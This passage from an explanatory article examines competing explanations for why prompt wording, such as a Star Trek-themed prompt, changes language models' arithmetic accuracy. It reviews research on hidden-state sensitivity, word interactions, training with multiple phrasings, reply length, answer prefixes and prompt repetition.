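Star Trek is common in training text, but that explains little. Football, recipes and the weather are common too, and Kojima and colleagues found that a remark about the weather did not improve a model's arithmetic. The suggestion about correct information is more specific because it would explain why a model might link the scene with accuracy. A researcher could test it by searching an open training collection for pages that mention Star Trek and contain calculations, then comparing their error rate with that of similar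 pages that don't mention the show. Battle offered the suggestion as a guess and said that, to some extent, he did not care about the reason.

Catherine Flick of Staffordshire University gave a different explanation, quoted in Business Insider's *AIs are more accurate at math if you ask them to respond* (2024). She said the prompt does not improve the model's understanding, and that the model "just accesses a different set of weights and probabilities".

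The part about probabilities is right, but the part about weights is wrong, at least for this model. A model's weights are its parameters, which stay the same while it answers questions. A prompt changes the activations, the temporary numbers that the model calculates from the text using its weights. Llama-2-70B uses all its layers' weights for every token, whether the text is about cookies or anomalies. Some other models, such as DeepSeek-V3, send each token through only some of their parts, so a different prompt can cause them to use different weights without altering any.

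With that correction, Flick's statement applies to every prompt, since even a comma changes the activations and probabilities. Her description rules out the idea that the model enjoys Star Trek, but it doesn't explain why this prompt should do better than another.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Both accounts become testable once they say what should happen with prompts other than the one they were invented to explain.

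| Change to the prompt | Familiar wording predicts | Implied characters predict | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other competent crews, such as surgeons or a submarine's officers | A gain only if the text is familiar | A gain | No direct test; skilled roles gave no reliable gain |
| An incompetent crew in equally familiar language | No loss | A loss | No direct test; "amateur" scored below "expert" |
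| The same competent crew in rarer words | A loss | Little change | No test on scenes; rarer words in the problem itself lowered scores |
| New questions | The gain remains | The gain remains | Neither fictional prompt beat an empty message |

The last row matters most for the prompts Battle and Gollapudi found. Changing the questions doesn't make a phrase less familiar or an officer less competent, so either account predicts a benefit on the evaluation set. The two fictional prompts showed no benefit there. Chance could have hidden a real benefit of a few points, but probably not one as large as their 22-point lead on the optimization set.

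The winning prompts without a story are a further difficulty. On the optimization set, these ten prompts beat the best hand-written messages by an average of 17 points, compared with 22 for the two fictional ones. One of these, Mistral-7B's rule about even and odd numbers, led by 20 points on 100 questions. The search, the altered opening of the reply or a difference in how the two sets were run may have produced that lead, and could have produced the starship prompt's lead as well.

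Llama-2-70B's two winning prompts without a story led by only 8 and 10 points. One could defend the fictional prompts by citing these leads and arguing that the comparison should stay within one model, but the search used just 25 and 10 questions in those cases, so the leads amount to two problems and one problem, respectively.

On new questions, only three of the twelve winners beat the empty message. One was the rule about even and odd numbers, and another was a request for more detailed descriptions. The third was Llama-2-13B's prompt, which contained an equation with a wrong solution and got five of ten problems right, compared with four for the empty message. A difference of one problem is not statistically meaningful, but if an implied character has a strong effect on accuracy, a prompt that presents a wrong answer should have noticeably lowered the score.

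The rule about even and odd numbers is also a problem for the familiarity account, though a smaller one. Such rules are common in programming exercises, so the text may well have low perplexity, but it is familiar as the introduction to a different task. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models succeeded despite irrelevant or misleading prompts, and Mistral-7B seems to have done the same here by following the solved examples.

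A direct test would vary familiarity and competence independently. A researcher could write four groups of scenes, describing capable or bungling crews in stock or unusual phrases, and measure each scene's perplexity to confirm the difference in familiarity. The scenes would not mention mathematics or careful checking, since that would amount to an instruction. A fifth group would consist of uninformative sentences of the same length, like the one that improved GPT-4's temperature conversions. If stock phrases helped whichever crew they described, that would favor familiarity as the explanation. If capable crews helped in both styles, that would favor the implied character. If all five groups helped equally, neither would explain the improvement, and researchers would still need to explain why a model does better with some text before the problem than with none.

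## Explanations from inside the model: representations, training and output

Explanations based on familiar wording and implied characters attribute a prompt's effect to the text the model learned from. Researchers can also trace how a change of wording affects the model's internal calculations, or measure how it changes the reply. These measurements don't depend on guessing what a starship setting suggests. But most of them concern small changes to multiple-choice questions, so readers have to infer what they imply for a prompt framed as a captain's log.

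### How far apart two prompts end up

Liu and Chu ask how much the probability of an answer can change between two prompts with the same meaning. At any layer, the prompts produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. The gradient g is a list of how fast the answer's log probability rises as each number in the hidden state rises. For small differences, multiplying each number's change by its rate and adding up the results gives the change in log probability:

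Δ log p ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀) = ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ

The double bars stand for the length of a list, treated as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the two arrows. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the change has an upper bound:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If a hidden state has only two numbers, and a new wording raises the first by 3 and the second by 4, the state moves a distance of 5. If the gradient is (0.08, 0.06), its length is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The actual change is 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48, close to the bound. If the gradient is (0.08, −0.06), the bound is still 0.5, but the two effects cancel and the probability doesn't change.

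Liu and Chu calculated both factors, the distance between prompts and the gradient, for eleven models with up to four billion parameters, using twelve templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but too slowly to stop the bound from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They argue that wording matters because language models push prompts with the same meaning apart.

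The measurements support a weaker claim, because a high bound allows a large change but does not show that one happens. Two random vectors of 3,000 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so if the directions were random, the typical change would be about a fiftieth of the bound. The formula is also reliable only when the hidden states are close together, and the main finding is that they are not. A bound that rises from layer to layer does not mean that the model becomes more sensitive, because every layer's bound limits the same change in the final probability, and the later bounds are looser.

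The distances are also not directly comparable with those for the image classifier. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists to length one before comparing them, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling, and part of the growth may come from the numbers in the lists getting larger. A good model should also produce some separation. Several of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is used to predict the next token, and a letter is much more likely to follow "Answer:" than to follow a list of options.

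This may also explain why, in nine of the eleven models, they found that the template accounted for more of the variation in the answer's raw score than the question did. A prompt that doesn't lead up to a letter may lower the score of every letter without changing which one is highest.

Liu and Chu tested causation directly. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from the other prompt, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability started at 2.49, which corresponds to a factor of about 12 in probability.

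| Depth of the replacement | Remaining difference in log probability | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| One quarter | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| One half | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The same pattern appeared in all eleven models. It shows that the effect of wording passes through the hidden state, but some reduction in the difference between answers was almost inevitable, because a model with the other prompt's complete internal state must give the other prompt's answer. The remaining differences presumably come from positions in the text that the researchers didn't alter. The procedure also doesn't fix the sensitivity to wording, since it makes one prompt behave like the other without showing which is better.

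The distances help rank kinds of change. In most comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonym replacements. A typing error often breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a synonym leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Models with higher bounds also tended to be more sensitive by an existing measure, but only within a series of related models. Each series has only two or three models, so this is weak evidence of a relationship.

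Wording can change how a model finds an answer as well as the numbers it works with. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and Rohr (2026) traced the parts of a model that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary however the sentence is arranged. The prompts fell into groups by structure, and the model used a different mechanism to identify the name in each group. This is only one simple task, but the result makes it less surprising that a prompt can help with one question and hurt with the next.

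### Splitting a score into word combinations

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for the change in the words of the question. Their method masks some of the words, records the model's score for the correct answer, and repeats this for every possible combination. The score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. An interaction is the part of the score that appears only when certain words are present together. For two words:

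I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

A "green hand" is a beginner, though neither word means that alone. Suppose a model's score for "beginner" is 0 with both words masked, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both visible. The interaction between the two words is 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.7. The same pattern of adding and subtracting gives the interactions for larger groups of words, and all the interactions add up exactly to the model's score.

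One of their examples asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed the model's answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the combination that expresses the point of the question had stopped contributing.

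Qin and colleagues found across all their questions that when the answer changed between templates, about half of the important interactions reversed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank by more than half, and only 3% to 7% were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions were unstable. The researchers conclude that testing only a model's answers misses much of its instability.

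Interactions add up to the score, so some of them must change whenever the score does. Splitting the score into interactions therefore describes the change without identifying its cause. The sensitivity measure, which runs from 0 (no change) to 2, also gives every reversal a 2, whatever its size. An interaction that goes from 0.12 to −0.01 has mostly disappeared, but it still scores 2.

They also found that interactions among many words were less stable than those among few. Some of this instability could come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction of k words combines 2ᵏ separate scores, so if a new template shifted each score by a small independent amount, the typical error in the interaction would be twice that amount for two words and 16 times for eight. Models may also respond erratically to the masked sentences because they are odd texts.

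### Four things that go with lower sensitivity

Qin and colleagues used their measure on 50 open models. The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the steadiest model was far from zero. Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- training on instructions and responses, compared with the same model before that training
- more parameters, within a series of models
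- a dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, compared with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the model
- solved examples in the prompt, with the largest drop usually coming from the first one

All four mainly made interactions among a few words more stable, with little effect on interactions among many words. The results also held in a test with paraphrases and reordered instructions. Qin and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models are less stable because a new template can send the text through different parts of the model. This is plausible, but the comparison of designs doesn't test it. It also can't explain the effect of the starship prompt, because Llama-2-70B is a dense model, which has no separate experts.

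Qin and colleagues' finding on size seems to conflict with that of Cao and colleagues, who found that larger Llama-2-chat models were no steadier than the smallest. But the two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues mostly changed capitalization and separators in multiple-choice questions and looked at interactions inside the model, while Cao and colleagues looked at scores for whole replies, in a comparison that slightly disadvantaged the larger models.

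That doesn't fully settle the question, because Su and colleagues also made tiny format changes and found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama's scores on exam questions were hardly steadier than the 8-billion one's. Larger models may well process a reformatted question more consistently, as Qin and colleagues report, but we can't yet assume that their scores will be steadier.

Every prompt in the Star Trek experiment included four solved examples, which should have made the model less sensitive to the system message. This fits the narrow spread in results among the hand-written messages and makes a large effect from an invented scene a little less likely.

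### Phrasings that pull in different directions

Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, examines one way training could make a model sensitive to prompt wording. During training, a program calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make the correct answer more probable. If the training data contain the same example in several phrasings, the program calculates a separate set of adjustments for each phrasing and normally averages them.

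Sadrieh measured these adjustments in Llama-3.2-1B. On 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments reduced their overall size by about a fifth. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, phrasings conflicted on 63% of the parameters. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the surface form of the text.

The 57% figure makes the disagreement seem larger than it is, because each dataset had about five usable phrasings and a parameter counts if just one of them pushes it in a different direction from the rest. If five phrasings pushed at random, 94% of parameters would count. The overall adjustments from different phrasings pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.54. Training on different phrasings therefore changes the model in mostly the same way, with considerable differences in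 detail.

The thesis also contains the figure of 54% for the match between phrasing and example. It comes from comparing two gaps:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst phrasing overall) / (average gap between the best and worst phrasing of each example)

In the invented table of five arithmetic questions in an earlier section, the best and worst phrasings overall were 20 points apart, and choosing the best and worst separately for each question gave a gap of 60 points. The fraction is therefore 1 − 20/60, or 67%. If one phrasing were best and another worst for every question, the fraction would be zero.

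In the thesis, the fraction exceeded 70% on some tasks but was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few phrasings did badly throughout. A high fraction doesn't prove that particular phrasings suit particular questions for a reason, because answers that changed randomly with each rewording would also produce a high fraction.

The proposed remedy, Prompt-TIES, combines the adjustments differently. It sets the smallest fifth of them to zero, checks whether the increases or the decreases to each parameter are larger in total, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If five phrasings change a parameter by 4, 3, 1, −2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1, while Prompt-TIES averages only the three positive values, which gives about 2.7. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops adjustments at random instead of the smallest ones.

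Sadrieh trained four models on 48 sets of questions and tested them on 11 others. For each question that a model could solve under at least one phrasing, he calculated the variance of the score across phrasings. In the two small models, the new methods roughly halved this variance to about 0.06, which is the variance for a question answered correctly in 14 of 15 phrasings. Accuracy fell somewhat in one of these models, while in the other the new methods were also the most accurate.

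The advantage disappeared in the two models with eight billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small added set, so the failure could be due to the training method or to the models' size. Even in the small models, results on the worst phrasing of each task improved little. Steadier answers were also not always right, since on one of the examples he inspected by hand, the retrained model gave the same wrong answer under every phrasing. Simply shuffling all the phrasings into the training data gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

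In a side experiment that helps check Liu and Chu's bound, he trained the two small models to produce similar hidden states at the end of the prompt for every phrasing of the same example. After training, these hidden states were much closer together than those of different examples, but the answers were no more consistent across phrasings, and the smaller model's accuracy dropped by 4.4 points. He measured closeness by the angle between hidden states, so this doesn't refute the bound. It does show that bringing the representations of two phrasings closer together is not enough to make a model answer them alike.

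### Longer working and better working

A prompt can also change an answer by changing what the model writes before answering. The simplest possibility is that some wordings lead to longer reasoning. In this invented example, accuracy depends only on the length of the reasoning, and the starship scene changes how often the model writes long reasoning.

| | Short working | Long working | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
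| Accuracy under either prompt | 60% | 75% | |
| Share of replies, plain prompt | 70% | 30% | 64.5% |
| Share of replies, starship prompt | 30% | 70% | 70.5% |

The starship prompt scores six points higher than the plain prompt overall, but no higher when answers of the same length are compared. Asking the model to show more of its working would be a simpler way to get the same gain.

Adding text to a prompt changes the length of replies. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), a model in thinking mode wrote its longest replies when the prompt included misleading information and its shortest when the information was helpful, so greater length did not indicate higher quality. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in nearly all the models tested.

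Models write more on hard problems and also fail more often on them, so longer replies would be less accurate on average even if length itself had no effect. Comparing replies to the same question partly controls for difficulty. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) made this comparison and found no stable link between length and accuracy in ordinary models, while in reasoning models the shorter replies were more often right. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time, and accuracy on those questions is highest at intermediate lengths.

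*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) provides the closest control by comparing longer and shorter versions of written reasoning that follow the same plan. In independently trained reasoning models, length made practically no difference on competition mathematics, with an effect of −0.005. Where longer reasoning did help, the benefit came from what the extra text did, such as checking a result.

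GSM8K, the test used in the Star Trek experiment, was an exception. Models without reasoning training did better on it with longer working, by 0.079 for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters. Battle and Gollapudi used a Mistral model of that size, and none of their three models had reasoning training. A prompt that drew out longer working could therefore have raised those models' scores, though it would probably not help a current reasoning model.

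### The first words of the reply

An answer prefix affects a model's reasoning more directly than a system message does, because the model continues from it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives an example with Olmo-3-7B, an open model without further training in reasoning. Starting the reply with line breaks and the word "okay" raised the model's accuracy and lengthened its average reply from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens.

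Reply length did not fully explain the difference in accuracy. Some other openings, including a scrap of mathematical typesetting code, produced replies about twice as long as those after "okay", but lower accuracy than no opening at all. When the researchers cut the replies off at equal lengths, the "okay" replies scored higher from 1,000 tokens onward. The paper's explanation, given in its title, is that the opening is a cue to a kind of text in the training data that contains reasoning.

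This is the best evidence that starting a reply with a few words that have no mathematical content can improve the mathematics that follows. It lends some support to the captain's log result, which also involved an opening, but it shows that such effects depend on the exact words. "Okay" resembles the way people begin to think aloud about a problem, unlike a ship's log. Openings chosen without considering this resemblance could just as easily make the mathematics worse.

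A prefix might also help simply by adding tokens, since each one gives the model another position at which to compute before it answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested this by putting meaningless filler between the question and the answer when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On two-fact addition, 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question didn't help.

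*Think Fast* (2026) found almost no benefit from filler in newer commercial models, even with 1,000 filler numbers after the problem. The studies differ in their tasks and models. The prompts in *Reading Between the Dots* also included solved examples with filler, which may have shown the models how to use it.

If the extra space does help, its position matters. Filler was useless before the problem, which is where the request to Command was placed. The captain's log came after the problem, but the model was about to write out its working anyway, which gave it far more room than a few sentences of fiction could add.

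### Repeating the prompt

Repeating the whole prompt is one change of wording that has both a clear effect and a mechanism that predicts it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. The second copy adds no facts or requests, so this is a minor change by the two-part test used earlier.

Repeating the problem might help because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When a model first processes "his tenth birthday" in Aku's problem, it has not yet reached the question about how many cookies each child eats. In a second copy, every word comes after the complete problem, so the model can use the question when it processes Aku's birthday again.

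The Google researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and told them not to reason. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce about as many significant losses as wins. Fourteen of the comparisons used two tasks designed to show the benefit. On one of these, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Repetition was also significantly better in at least 33 of the other 56 comparisons.

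Several results support this mechanism. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, an order in which the model has to process the options before it reaches the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, and replies were no longer than before, so neither a longer prompt nor a longer reply can explain the gains.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) traces a related effect to the same restriction. Models did over 14 points better on multiple-choice questions about a passage when the passage came first. When it came last, the model had to process the options without any information from the passage. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no gain from repeating only the question, perhaps because the model still processes the passage only once.

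The benefit of repetition depends on the model not writing out its working. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost one and made no significant difference in the rest. They point out that a model's working often begins by restating the problem, which has much the same effect as a second copy. In *Think Fast*, which tested newer models without written working, one extra copy gave a small improvement, and adding up to 50 copies gave no further improvement.

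### From wording in general to one starship

Repetition is a useful comparison because its explanation predicts which prompts should improve, roughly how much they should improve relative to one another, and when the benefit should fade. The accounts based on hidden states and interactions can't predict any of these. Liu and Chu's bound limits the size of a change but not its direction, so it applies equally to prompts that help and prompts that hurt. The argument would be the same if a cooking programme replaced the starship. Unstable interactions likewise show that a scene could alter an answer, but they give no reason to expect the new answer to be right.

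Sadrieh's results fit this case better. They make it more plausible that, as suggested earlier, the search found a prompt that suited its own 50 questions but had no advantage on others. Such a prompt could be about a starship or about even and odd numbers. This would explain why a search might select a strange prompt, but the Star Trek theme itself would be due to chance.

Only a change in what the model writes in its reply could explain a lasting benefit from this prompt in particular, and researchers can test for this without examining the model's internals. They could have Llama-2-70B solve the same problems after the captain's log and after a plain opening, then compare the length of the working, the number of steps and how often the model checks a result. They could then delete the log, keep the working unchanged and have the model give its final answer again. If the answers stayed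 the same, the log would have acted through the working, and a plain request for similar working might do just as well.
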